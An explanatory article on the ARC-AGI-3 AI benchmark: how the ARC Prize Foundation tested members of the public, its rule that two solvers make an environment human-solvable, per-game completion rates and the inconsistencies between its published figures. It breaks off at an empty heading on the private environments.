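# Human baseline testing and scoring in ARC-AGI-3

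## What ARC-AGI-3 asks of a player

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark for artificial intelligence that consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation launched it on 25 March 2026. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave the headline result as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." Frontier AI means the most capable models of the day. The Foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), says that humans "can solve 100% of the environments", where an environment is one game, and that frontier systems "score below 1%".

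The paper's wording is more careful, because the human and AI figures were measured differently. For the human figure, the Foundation tested members of the public in person and counted an environment as solvable once at least two of them had finished it. For the AI figure, it averaged scores that compare the number of actions a system took with the number taken by people, under a rule that it revised on 14 April 2026. A person who finished an environment in three times the usual number of moves would still count towards the human 100%, while an AI system that played the same way would score far below 100% despite completing every level. AI systems have since reached the top of the scale, as the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* show, so the gap in the launch claim describes AI systems as of March 2026.

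François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series, founded ARC Prize with Mike Knoop, and Greg Kamradt is its president. According to its *A North Star for AGI*, the organisation's mission is to identify, measure and eventually close the gap between people and machines on tasks that are simple for people and hard for the best AI. ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and AGI for artificial general intelligence. The first two versions, from 2019 and 2025, were static puzzles in which the solver studied a few before-and-after pairs of coloured grids, worked out the rule and applied it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 is the first version in which the solver has to act to learn anything. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on the previous year's competition, describes the aim of all three versions as "easy for humans, hard for AI". The designers were therefore aiming for a wide gap between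 people and machines at launch.

### The grid, the controls and the levels

Every environment shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. A person sees the grid as a picture on a screen, while a program can receive it as a table of numbers from 0 to 15. The grid changes only when the player acts. Some moves set off a short animation, after which the grid stays still until the next move, so quick reflexes don't help.

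ARC Prize's *Actions*, a page of the official documentation, lists the controls as five keys, an undo command, a click on any single cell, and a reset. Four of the keys correspond loosely to up, down, left and right. The environment's designer decides what the fifth does, which may be to rotate a piece, pick something up or set a plan in motion. Most environments use only some of these controls. The player can see which ones are available but has to find out what they do, and where clicking is possible, the screen doesn't show which of the 4,096 cells will respond. Undo was a late addition. People who tried three early games in the summer of 2025 wanted a way to step back, and the Foundation promised one in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), though not for every game.

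The player is never told a game's goal. The start screen of one of those early games, preserved in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Game*, read: "You need to play the game to discover controls, rules, and goal." In its official runs, the Foundation's prompt tells AI models only that this is a game and that the aim is to win. The agent in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) is likewise not told what any action does or what the colours mean. Its only feedback is a counter that goes up when it clears a level, so it gets no credit for coming close.

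In some environments, a bar on the screen shows how many steps remain, and the level restarts when they run out. After a game over, the only command that works is reset. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) states that for an AI player, a reset counts as an action, and that the player can retry the current level but cannot go back to a completed one or restart the whole environment to seek a better run.

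The games have no instructions, so the Foundation relies only on what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic understanding of the world that people share whatever their schooling. This includes knowing that objects persist and collide, that shapes have an inside and an outside, that things fall and bounce, and that some things move with a purpose. The designers use no letters, numbers, pictures of flowers or keys, or conventions such as green for "go". The environments have four-character names, such as ls20 or vc33, that reveal nothing about them.

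They also try to keep the environments different from one another, and they have a rough test for this. If a single program could solve two environments while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the two games probably share too much.

Every environment has at least six levels, which the player takes in order. The first serves as a tutorial on the basic mechanics, so the designers made it easy and accept that random key presses will occasionally complete it. Later levels are harder because they combine what earlier ones introduced. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes this progression in the preview version of ls20. On the first level, the player moves about a map and changes the shape of a key so that it opens the exit. The second level adds items that refill the supply of steps, the third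 gives the key a colour as well as a shape, and by the eighth the player can see only part of the map.

A player can clear an early level with a mistaken theory of how the environment works, and the mistake may not show until the next level. An early agent that Wu and colleagues built cleared the first level of the environment wa30 on the theory that it was pushing boxes around, then failed the second by acting on the same theory.

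### Intelligence as efficient learning

The design of ARC-AGI-3 goes back to Chollet's 2019 proposal that intelligence is skill-acquisition efficiency, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* rephrases as a question: "how quickly can you learn new skills?" The definition separates a skill from the learning that produced it. A program may play Go better than any human, but if it needed more practice games than a person could play in many lifetimes, its strength is little evidence of how well it would handle a new game. Chollet's definition therefore takes into account what a learner knew beforehand, how much experience it needed, how wide a range of tasks it can handle and how far those tasks are from anything it has met. If two learners start with the same knowledge and become equally good at the same new task, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent by this standard.

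The Foundation says ARC-AGI-3 evaluates "fluid adaptive efficiency on novel tasks". Psychologists use "fluid" to describe reasoning that does not rely on stored knowledge, which explains the ban on letters and cultural symbols. The tasks must be novel because a player who has seen a game before can remember instead of learning. Efficiency has to be measured, and measuring it involves human players.

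Clearing a level in 40 actions may be good or bad for an AI system, depending on the level. In vc33, the first level takes fewer than five actions and the sixth about 50, so 40 would be hopeless on the first but respectable on the sixth. For many levels, a patient expert or a search program could find the shortest possible solution, but newcomers have no fair chance of matching it because they have to use some moves to find out what the keys do and what the goal is. How many such moves are reasonable depends on the learner, so it can't be worked out from the level's layout. The Foundation therefore watches people who have never seen the environment and counts their actions.

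The Foundation also defines AGI by comparison with people, as a system that can learn whatever they can learn, just as efficiently. ARC Prize's pre-launch web page, *ARC-AGI-3*, calls humans the only existing proof of general intelligence. A benchmark that defines its target this way needs data on people, even though human learning may not be the right standard for every purpose.

Human players also show whether an environment can be finished. When a game explains nothing, an outsider cannot easily tell whether it is hard or broken. If no AI system can finish an environment, the failure might reflect the limits of AI, or the designer might have hidden the goal so well that nobody could find it. If ordinary people have finished the environment with no more guidance than the AI had, that rules out the second explanation.

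### Action, first run and action efficiency

An action is one move, click or command that the player sends to the environment. Thinking doesn't count as an action, and neither does anything an AI system does internally, such as writing out its reasoning or running a calculation with a tool. The official definition refers to input that "affects" the state of the environment, so it is slightly unclear whether a click on a cell that does nothing counts. In practice, such clicks seem to count. When ARC Prize described how one agent played vc33 in the 2025 preview, it included nearly 350 clicks that had no result in the agent's moves.

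A first run is a player's only attempt at an environment, which they have never seen before. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this shows the ability to learn something new, whereas players repeating an environment can reproduce a solution they already have. The preview showed this difference when persistent players replayed the same games until they eventually reached the theoretical minimum number of moves. They had become very good at those games, but their final move counts no longer reflected the effort of learning them.

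Action efficiency measures how few actions a player needs to complete a level on first contact, including those used to explore. In the opening level of ls20, for example, stepping on a switch changes an icon elsewhere on the screen (Banwait, 2026, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*). The following counts are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. A newcomer uses four actions to try the direction keys and learn which object she controls. She wanders for six more, happens to step on the switch and sees the icon change. She walks to the exit, which takes eight actions, but it does not open. She now suspects that the icon has to match something at the exit, so she goes back to the switch, gets the shape right and returns, which takes another 14. She completes the level in 32 actions.

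Someone who knew the level in advance might have finished it in 14 moves. The newcomer used the other 18 to find out how the level works, and they count in full. The Foundation calls these two kinds of moves execution and exploration, and it deliberately adds them together because every player without instructions has to do some of both. Her total would still be 32 if she had paused for five minutes before going back to the switch. If she had replayed the level the next day in 14 moves, that run would not count at all.

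The technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* lists time, computing power, data and risk alongside actions as things a learner can use up, but it folds them all into a single count of actions, which it calls an "opinionated decision". It gives practical reasons for this choice: counting actions penalizes blind trial and error, a player who makes fewer moves also runs into fewer hazards, and moves can be counted in the same way for people and machines. In *ARC Prize 2025* the Foundation goes further and treats action efficiency and learning efficiency as the same thing. This assumption is built into the benchmark, but it might not always hold. As the example of the invented newcomer shows, two players who learn equally fast will get different totals if one prefers to think and the other prefers to try things out.

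### The three sets of environments

A first run is harder to arrange for an AI model than for a person, because the model's training data may include anything on the internet, and developers can tune a system to games that anyone can download. The Foundation therefore keeps most of the environments private. The launch announcement mentioned hundreds of environments, but the three sets in the technical paper total 135.

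The public set has 25 environments, which anybody can play in a browser. According to *Schema* (2026), a study of an AI agent that played all of them, they contain 183 levels. The semi-private set has 55 environments, which the Foundation uses to test commercial models through an API. This sends the games to another company's computers, and the Foundation acknowledges a small risk that they leak. The fully private set also has 55 environments. It is used for the prize competition, and very few partners have access to it.

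The Foundation deliberately made the public environments easier, for people as well as for AI, and chose them to be clear and fun. It calls the private ones "significantly more difficult for both humans and AI" and says their mechanics overlap little with those of the public set, so practice on the public games should be of limited help. A 60% score on the public set is therefore not equivalent to 60% on the semi-private set, and the Foundation keeps public-set results off its official leaderboard.

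The private environments are not open to general academic use, so independent studies of ARC-AGI-3 mostly concern the 25 public games. The step-by-step recordings of human play that ARC Prize released in April 2026 come from the same games. Outside researchers can therefore check the human baseline only on the public games, which are the easiest, and have to rely on the Foundation's own account for the 110 environments that decide official scores and prizes.

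## How members of the public were tested

In July 2025 the Foundation put three early games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, online as a preview. ARC Prize reported that August that over 1,200 people had played more than 3,900 games within about a month. This was the Foundation's first large collection of human play, but it decided not to score AI systems against it. It kept the recordings to show how much action counts vary between levels and between games.

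The public recordings could not serve as a baseline because nobody could verify that a run was a player's first. The recordings came from players with accounts, but the site also let people play anonymously, so someone could practise a game, sign up, and then record a "first" run that was really their fifth. Replaying was probably common. People averaged a little over three plays each when only three games were open, so unless nearly everyone tried all three, many of the plays were repeats. Including practised players in the baseline would have set an unfairly high standard for an AI system seeing a game for the first time.

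The Foundation therefore promised a controlled study with more than 200 participants for the full launch, and it ended up testing more than 400.

### A session at the test centre

The Foundation tested people for ARC-AGI-3 in small sessions every Monday, Wednesday and Friday at a dedicated centre in San Francisco. It tested this often because developers were building several environments at once and wanted to find out quickly whether members of the public could finish them. For ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the benchmark, the Foundation had tested hundreds of people at a time, with two or three months between rounds.

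Greg Kamradt, the Foundation's president, described how games were tested in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*. A game started as a written idea, was played within the team, and then went to an "external" stage with people who had never seen it. If these testers couldn't beat it, the developers reworked it. Staff also watched recordings to see where players got stuck. The sessions therefore served as quality control for the games as well as a measurement of people.

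Each session lasted 90 minutes. Participants received between $115 and $140 for attending, plus $5 for every environment they solved. Staff never mentioned the ARC Prize Foundation or AI testing. According to ARC Prize's April 2026 post on the study, participants got the same short prompt as the models, although most of it explains how a model should submit its moves. ARC Prize added in its September post on the model GPT-6 Astra that participants had no scratch pad and could not run code.

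Participants had one attempt at each environment, though they could reset a level that had gone wrong. Each environment had a soft limit of 20 minutes and a hard limit of 30. The designers intended a person to be able to finish any environment in about 20 minutes, and most in a few minutes.

Testing in person prevented anonymous practice. Secrecy also helped, because most of the games had never been online. The exceptions are games from the preview. Earlier versions of ls20, ft09 and vc33 had been public since July 2025. Three more games served as a hidden test in a competition for AI agents, and that August the Foundation said it would release them within weeks. Two of these, lp85 and sp80, are now in the public set. The human data that the Foundation released in April include 99 plays of these five games. If some of those sessions took place after the games went online, a participant could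 have played one before. However, people played the preview online from many places, so few of them are likely to have visited a test centre in San Francisco.

The technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. The median was 8.1 minutes for successful attempts and 5.9 for unsuccessful ones, so half of the failures ended well before either limit. The end of a session could cut off at most one attempt per visit, so most people who failed an environment probably gave up on it.

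Participants earned a $5 bonus for each game they solved and no bonus for a failure. Someone who had made no progress after six minutes might therefore earn more by moving on to another game than by persisting. Some participants counted as failures could perhaps have finished with more time and a stronger incentive to continue, but the data cannot show how many.

In a March 2026 thread about *ARC-AGI-3* on the forum Hacker News, a user called Zedseayou, who thought they had been a tester for these games, recalled playing 25 of them in 90 minutes, or 3.6 minutes per game, about half the median. They also remembered being told to keep the number of actions low, an instruction that is not in the published prompt for models. They wrote that, in practice, the bonus pushed people to solve games quickly, so the human action counts are probably higher than they needed to be.

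An anonymous recollection that begins with "I think" is weak evidence of what staff told people. But the point about money doesn't depend on it, because the public fee schedule offers payment for solves and nothing extra for a short route.

### Totals that don't quite agree

The technical paper reports 486 participants, 414 candidate environments, 2,893 attempts and 427.9 hours of play. An attempt is a first run, finished or not, and it can count even if the player clears no levels. The table in the April post lists the results of all 50 runs for five of the public environments, and 7 of those runs scored zero.

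The Foundation excluded sessions it judged to be low effort, a reasonable precaution when participants earn most of their money by turning up. But someone who has lost interest and someone who is stuck can look much the same in a recording. If staff excluded too many participants who were stuck, the remaining data would overstate how well people play the games.

The Foundation's three main accounts of the study give different figures:

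| | *ARC-AGI-3*, technical paper | ARC Prize, April 2026 | ARC Prize, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 486 | 458 | approximately 500 |
| Fee for attending | $115 to $140 | about $130 | $115 |
| People per environment | exactly 10 | "around ten"; 10 to 54 in its table | not given |
| Environments attempted per person | about 6 (total attempts divided by participants) | not given | approximately nine per session |

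The April post gives 458 participants and the paper gives 486, a difference of 28 people, or about 6%. The post could have left out people whose whole session was low effort while the paper included them, but this is a guess, because the post doesn't mention exclusions. Or the Foundation may have recounted, since the paper's current version is dated six days after the post. Either way, the difference is too small to affect much.

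The number of people who tried each environment is less certain. According to the paper, exactly 10 members of the public tried each one, but 2,893 attempts across 414 candidates average only 7 each. The developers may have withdrawn weak candidates early. This is a simpler explanation than the exclusion of low-effort attempts, which would have had to remove about 30% of all attempts to bring the average down from 10 to 7. The 25 public environments account for 342 attempts. If each of the 110 private ones had 10, that leaves 1,451 attempts for the 279 candidates that were never included in the benchmark, or about 5 each. It would be reasonable to stop testing a game after five people had failed to understand it.

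Exclusions cannot explain why some environments have more than 10 players. In the April table, only 5 of the 25 public environments have exactly 10 plays, while 19 have between 11 and 15, and lp85 has 54. Perhaps staff used lp85 as a warm-up or retested it after each of several revisions, but the post gives no reason. The post also refers to 10 testers for re86, but its table lists 11. ARC Prize's current documentation, *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, says only that "multiple first-time players" try each game.

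"Exactly 10" understates the number of players for the public set, but the error is harmless because extra players make the results more reliable. There is no published table to check for the private environments. An average of 7 attempts per candidate is consistent with 10 players for every private environment, but also with fewer for some of them, in which case their human results would depend on only a few people.

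The third discrepancy is in the number of attempts each person made. The paper's totals imply about six per participant, while the September post says approximately nine per session. Nine fits a 90-minute session better. The average recorded attempt lasted just under 9 minutes, so nine would take about 80 minutes and leave 10 for the introduction and the changes between games. Six would take about 53 minutes, leaving more than half an hour unaccounted for.

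If 486 people attempted nine environments each, they made almost 4,400 attempts, about a third of which are missing from the paper's total. Low-effort exclusions might explain the whole gap, but a third is a lot to exclude, and the published medians would then describe the more committed part of the sample. The Foundation may instead have discarded runs on games that it later revised, or "approximately nine" may be a loose estimate made months afterwards. A list of every session for all 414 candidates, with the excluded runs marked, would settle the question.

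The September post uses the figure of nine to compare what people and AI cost. It divides the $115 fee by nine to get $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. The paper's totals imply six attempts per person, which would raise the cost to about $19, or over $23 at the upper fee of $140. The figure for people is therefore less exact than its two decimal places suggest, but they still cost far less than the AI runs in that post, which cost between $17,000 and $50,000 each.

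*VISTA* (2026), a paper by Qiushi Han and colleagues about an AI agent that keeps a visual record of the games it plays, repeats the figures of 486 participants and ten players per game without the caveats.

### Whom the participants represent

The April post calls the work a "controlled study" but also refers to a "small uncontrolled panel". Both descriptions are fair, because the Foundation controlled the conditions (the room, the time, the prompt and the single attempt) but not who took part. The post says that participants varied in education, income, job sector and age, and the technical paper includes a chart of their demographics. However, the Foundation did not try to match the population of the United States, or even of San Francisco.

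Nearly 500 people took part, but only around ten saw any given environment, so the total overstates the sample behind each result. A different ten might have made an environment look noticeably easier or harder.

Everyone in the sample was able to spend 90 minutes at a test centre in San Francisco on a Monday, Wednesday or Friday. François Chollet wrote in the *ARC-AGI-3* thread that a large fraction of the testers were unemployed or under-employed. He presented this as a strength of the study, noting that many AI benchmarks use people with doctorates as their human comparison, whereas the Foundation had hired "regular folks" and not Stanford graduate students.

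The remark about employment rules out one kind of elite sample, but it is less informative about puzzle ability. People are out of work for many reasons, and in a city full of technology companies some of them will be programmers between jobs. How often participants play video games seems more likely to matter for a game without instructions, and employment status is a poor substitute for measuring that.

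In the same thread, another user passed on complaints by scaling01, a commentator on X, who argued that the Foundation's "regular people" were people who had signed up to solve puzzles. According to the September post, the Foundation did not select participants for puzzle-solving experience or ability. This doesn't fully answer the objection that the participants selected themselves. If an invitation mentions puzzles, a researcher can accept everyone who applies and still end up with a group that likes puzzles.

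The amount of self-selection depends on what the invitation said, which neither the April nor the September post describes. The fee would have reduced it, since participants received $115 to $140 for an hour and a half, or roughly $77 to $93 an hour, enough to attract people with no particular love of puzzles. Participants were probably still somewhat more willing to puzzle things out than the average adult, but there is no good way to tell by how much.

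The Foundation's sample is much better evidence that the games can be finished than of how efficiently a typical person plays them. A few people finishing a game is enough to show that it can be finished, whoever they were, but measuring typical efficiency requires a sample that resembles typical people.

### How the study compares with reporting standards

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting evaluations of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology. It was not written for games and does not bind the Foundation, but its guidance on human baselines applies to almost any test. Under the standard, developers should report the number of participants, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. They should also report how much time people had, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the AI's, and explain their choice if they summarize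 human performance with a figure other than the mean.

The Foundation does well on several of these points. It states the time limits, the fees and which aids people lacked, and explains why it compares AI with a ranked human result rather than an average. It also goes beyond the standard by publishing 342 step-by-step recordings, about 12% of the paper's total attempts, so anyone can recount the actions on the public games.

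Recruitment is the weakest point, because the dispute over self-selection depends on it. The participant numbers are a smaller weakness, since a reader has to choose between two totals. The April post says that people and AI received identical information, but this covers only the prompt, not how each perceives the screen. One reader in the Hacker News thread pointed out that the human testers presumably did not have to read the games as raw data.

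Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) studied the same 25 public games independently in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*. They recruited 64 people through Prolific, an online service for finding paid study participants, and asked them to think aloud while they played. Their paper includes the instructions participants saw, states that an ethics board approved the study and that everyone gave informed consent, and specifies which participants are missing from the data and why. The Foundation's April post announcing the release of participants' recordings mentions neither ethics review nor consent.

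Liu and colleagues documented their testing better than the Foundation did, but their sample was no more representative. Participants had to beat a practice game within ten minutes before they could continue. Each formal game had a limit of 60 minutes, twice the Foundation's, and the published data contain only the 144 runs in which the player finished. The data suit research on how people work out a game's rules, but they cannot show how many people would fail. The Foundation's data are more useful for that because they include failed runs.

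The Foundation believes its study is the largest of its kind for an AI benchmark. *VISTA* describes another game benchmark that takes its human score from the median of 106 people, also recruited through Prolific. Online recruitment reaches people outside one city, but the researcher can't see who is at the keyboard. The Foundation chose supervision over geographical spread, which is sensible because the measurement depends on nobody having seen the game before.

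A footnote in the September post refers readers to "the ARC-AGI-3 human testing paper". This most likely means the technical paper, which has its own section on human testing. There is no sign of a separate publication under that name. ARC Prize's blog index in June 2026 listed the April post as its only item on human testing, and in October Liu and colleagues still cited only the technical paper and the April post for the official human data.

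## When an environment counts as solvable by humans

The Foundation first used the test sessions to decide which environments to keep. It counts an environment as solvable by humans if at least two participants independently completed every level on their first run. The number of participants who failed doesn't matter, so an environment that two people finished and eight gave up on still passes.

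In the technical paper *ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation calls this an "easy for humans" threshold. Passing it made a game eligible, but the Foundation could still drop the game for another reason, for example because it was too similar to one already in the benchmark.

### Reworking games that people couldn't finish

If fewer than two participants solved a game, it went back to its developer, who first checked how many people had completed each level. If most players cleared the first three levels but stopped on the fourth, the likely cause was a mechanic that was unclear on screen or an unintended jump in difficulty. The developer then watched replays of that level to see what people had tried, and changed it. A revised game needed new testers because the earlier ones had already played it.

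This is a sensible way to get rid of confusing games, but the completion rates only revealed obstacles that stopped human players. Developers fixed those and left any that stopped only AI models. Some of the gap between people and AI models at launch may therefore have come from the editing, since the Foundation had adapted the games to one of the two groups it was comparing.

### Keeping random play from winning

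Two solves would mean little if somebody could finish a game by pressing keys at random. After the 2025 preview, ARC Prize admitted that some of the early games had been "too friendly to random search". The program that won the preview competition, StochasticGoose, learned to predict which actions would change the picture but otherwise relied on chance to find a winning combination. It cleared 18 levels in 255,964 actions.

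Before accepting a game into the full benchmark, the Foundation had programs play it at random in three tests. The first ran for up to 50,000 steps and checked that no level was beaten by chance. The second ran for a million steps and required that no level after the first be beaten. The third also ran for a million steps and mostly checked for crashes and corrupted game states.

Such tests show whether a random player won, but not how likely a win was, so the Foundation's software also mapped each level. It started from the opening state, tried the available actions and recorded every state they led to, merging routes that arrived at the same state. From a complete map, the software can calculate the exact probability that a player who picks actions at random will win. Some levels have too many states to map completely, but a partial map still gives limits on that probability. The Foundation's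 rule was that random play should win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries.

First levels are an exception because they serve as tutorials. Random play wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 tries, about 28 times as often as the limit of 1 in 10,000 allows. The paper, however, states that limit for levels in general and describes the 50,000-step test as covering every level. At odds of 1 in 355, random play would probably win ls20's first level within 50,000 steps unless each try lasted more than 200 steps.

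The later levels make it very unlikely that people finished a game by chance. Suppose a six-level game has five later levels, each exactly at the limit for random success. The chance of clearing all five at random, with one try at each, is 1 in 100 billion billion. Participants could retry levels, but not nearly often enough to make success by chance plausible. If two of them finished a game, they had worked out at least most of what it required.

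The limit gives less protection against a program that searches systematically. A random player keeps returning to states it has already seen, while a program that remembers them can avoid doing so and may win far sooner than the odds for random play imply. The Foundation's main protection against such search is the score, which penalizes every extra action.

### What two solvers out of ten can show

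Two solves establish that a person can finish the game without instructions. They are much weaker evidence of how many people can. If ten players come at random from a population in which a share *p* can solve the game, the chance that at least two of them solve it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^10 − 10*p*(1 − *p*)^9

The second term is the chance that nobody solves it, and the third is the chance that exactly one person does. The formula gives these results:

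| Share of people who can solve the game | Chance that it passes with ten players |
|---|---|
| 5% | 9% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 62% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 50% | 99% |

A game that half the population can solve almost always passes the threshold, and one that only 5% can solve usually fails. For games in between, the result depends a good deal on who happens to be tested. The test results also give only a rough estimate of the share of people who can solve a game. If two out of ten people solve it, a standard 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 3% to 56%.

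The threshold is also a fixed number of people rather than a proportion, so it gets easier to meet as more people play. A game that 10% of people can solve passes 26% of the time with ten players but 42% of the time with 14, the number who played the public game bp35.

Trying many candidates makes the problem worse. If the Foundation had tested 100 games on ten people each, and only 10% of people could solve each game, about 26 games would have passed. The Foundation could then have truthfully said that every game in its benchmark had been solved by at least two people. The results would also have made those 26 games look easier than they were. On average, 2.3 of the ten players would have solved each one, suggesting a solve rate of 23% instead of 10%, because only games that happened to get capable players would have passed. Revising and retesting a game gives it more chances to pass. A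 10% game tested on ten new people in each of three rounds would have a 60% chance of passing at least once, even if the two revisions between rounds had no effect on its difficulty.

The Foundation kept 135 of 414 candidate environments and has not published a breakdown of why it dropped the other 279. If most of them failed the threshold, a fair number of borderline games may have passed by luck. Luck would have had little effect if the Foundation dropped most of them for being dull, repetitive or too easy to win at random. The 414 might also include early versions of games the Foundation later kept.

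momom2, a user of the forum LessWrong, calls the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning the practice of trying many analyses and reporting the one that gives the desired result. This is partly fair. The Foundation would have arrived at 100% whether 400 of its candidates had passed or only 40, because it would have discarded the rest. The figure describes a rule that the Foundation enforced and could not have come out lower. But p-hacking usually involves keeping quiet about the discarded attempts, and the Foundation states both its threshold and its number of candidates. A more useful figure would be the share of candidates that passed on their first test, which would show how reliably the designers can make a game that people are able to finish.

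### Completion rates on the public games

momom2 also objects that the paper has no analysis of how many people solve each environment. For the 25 public games, ARC Prize supplied the numbers in its April post:

| Environment | Levels | Plays | Solves | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 6 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| cd82 | 6 | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| tu93 | 9 | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| sc25 | 6 | 15 | 10 | 67% |
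| m0r0 | 6 | 11 | 7 | 64% |
| vc33 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| ar25 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| cn04 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| sk48 | 8 | 14 | 7 | 50% |
| tr87 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| ls20 | 7 | 13 | 6 | 46% |
| re86 | 8 | 11 | 5 | 45% |
| tn36 | 7 | 14 | 6 | 43% |
| sb26 | 8 | 12 | 5 | 42% |
| ft09 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| dc22 | 6 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| lf52 | 10 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| s5i5 | 8 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| wa30 | 9 | 14 | 5 | 36% |
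| ka59 | 7 | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| lp85 | 8 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| su15 | 9 | 13 | 3 | 23% |
| g50t | 7 | 14 | 3 | 21% |
| sp80 | 6 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| bp35 | 9 | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| **All** | **183** | **342** | **145** | **42%** |

People solved the public games in 42% of attempts, and in 15 of the 25 games, most of the people who tried failed. These results are hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of "easy for humans", especially since the Foundation chose these games for being clear and fun. Few people would call a game easy if 12 out of 14 people failed it, even though it is solvable.

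The outlier, lp85, accounts for almost a sixth of all plays. ARC Prize attributes this to the game's early inclusion as a preview environment in July 2025. If developers revised the game during testing, some of its 54 players may have had a harder version, which could help explain why only 28% finished. Without lp85, the overall completion rate rises to 45%.

The Foundation says that "typically five or more" people solved each environment. This holds for the public set, where the median number of solvers is five and 16 of the 25 games had at least that many. These counts are also good evidence that most of the games did not qualify by luck. If only 10% of people could solve a game, five or more out of ten players would solve it in about one test in 600, and five or more out of 15 would do so in about one in 80. The doubtful cases are the games near the threshold, bp35 and sp80 with two solvers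 each, and g50t, ka59 and su15 with three.

Even for those, there is some independent evidence. Liu and colleagues collected 144 successful runs from online participants, covering all 25 public games, so people outside the Foundation's test centre have finished them too.

The 42% completion rate depends on what the Foundation counts as an attempt. According to the technical paper, a session had to include more than 30 actions and last less than 30 minutes. People who gave up within the first 30 actions don't count as failures. If read literally, the time limit would also exclude people who were still playing when staff stopped them at 30 minutes. Including both groups would lower the completion rate, whereas paying people to persist might have raised it.

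### Where players stopped

A completion rate does not distinguish between someone who never understood the controls and someone who got stuck on the last level. The Foundation also published the number of levels cleared in the ten best runs of each game, which shows whether a game is hard only at the start or hard throughout.

One example is cd82, an environment with six levels. Eight of the 11 players finished it. Two others cleared only two levels, and since the list shows the ten best runs, the eleventh player cannot have cleared more than two either. Everyone who completed the third level finished the game. The Foundation describes this as a steep onboarding curve rather than overall difficulty, meaning that the hard part was learning how the game worked.

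At least ten of the 14 players cleared six or more of bp35's nine levels, and four of them cleared eight, but only two completed the ninth. Most players therefore understood enough to get through two thirds of the game, even though its 14% completion rate makes it look like the hardest in the set to understand.

In some games, people got stuck either early or late. Of the 11 people who tried lf52, three cleared at most one level. The other eight all reached the tenth and last level, and four of them stopped there. The split was almost as sharp in ka59, where five people cleared at least five of the seven levels and five cleared one or none. In sp80, people dropped out at almost every stage.

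The technical paper reports 1,614 completed levels across all the public games. There would have been 2,543 if everyone had finished every game they tried, so people completed about 63% of the levels. This is higher than the 42% figure largely because some players got well into a game without finishing it. Their progress doesn't count toward the solvability threshold, although it would have been very informative to a developer revising the game.

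### The same rule in ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 also required two solvers for each task, and people had two attempts at each, as AI systems did. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that 407 people took part and that two to ten of them tried each task. The Foundation discarded the tasks that failed, whereas it sent failed ARC-AGI-3 games back for revision. ARC Prize's web summary of the paper, also titled *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), reports that the Foundation tested 1,417 tasks and that some of the rejects were so difficult that it considered using them for an "ARC-AGI-2 Extreme".

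The older threshold was looser in one respect than that of ARC-AGI-3, where a player has to clear every level. Almost a third of the older candidate tasks had more than one test grid, and a task could advance if two people had solved just one of them. Chollet and colleagues add that two testers later completed every task in the evaluation sets, so those tasks should all have been solved in full.

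The dispute over the human score began with the launch of ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize (2025) published a table with two human results. The "human panel" scored 100%, meaning that at least two people solved each task, while individual testers averaged 60% on the semi-private set. An AI system that scored 80% would be well below the panel but well above the average tester. Critics objected that the Foundation gave more prominence to the 100% figure, which no individual had achieved.

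The critics also pointed to the 98% that the same table gives for people on ARC-AGI-1. They took it to be one person's score, because two people had tried that benchmark's private tasks and scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025*. On this reading, the table compared an individual's score with a panel's, which made ARC-AGI-2 look slightly easier for people than ARC-AGI-1, although it was designed to be harder. However, according to a note under the table, the human results for ARC-AGI-1 come from the public tasks, so the 98% may be a panel score. The table doesn't explain the figure well enough to tell.

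The 60% reflects skipped tasks as well as ability. Chollet and colleagues counted an attempt whenever somebody looked at a task for more than five seconds, and the $5 bonus per solved task gave people a reason to skip difficult ones. The average also depends on which tasks it includes. The same paper reports 62% for all attempts, including those on tasks that the Foundation later rejected, and 75% when it averages success over the final tasks. The 75% is probably higher because the final tasks include a large, easier training set.

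Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2*, a benchmark guide by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says in one sentence that each evaluation task can be solved by at least two people and that the average human score is 60%. Giving both results is the clearest way to report them, because it shows that people can solve the tasks and how well paid members of the public did on them. The equivalent figures for the public games of ARC-AGI-3 would be 100% and 42%. But ARC Prize's *Task sp80*, the web page for a game that two out of 12 testers solved, gives only the 100% figure for humans.

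The 60% and 42% figures do not show that ARC-AGI-3 is harder for people by any definite amount, because the two benchmarks set different kinds of tasks. An ARC-AGI-2 task is a single puzzle that took people a little over two minutes, with a second attempt if the first was wrong. An ARC-AGI-3 environment has six to ten levels, and a player must complete them all in one session.

### The private environments

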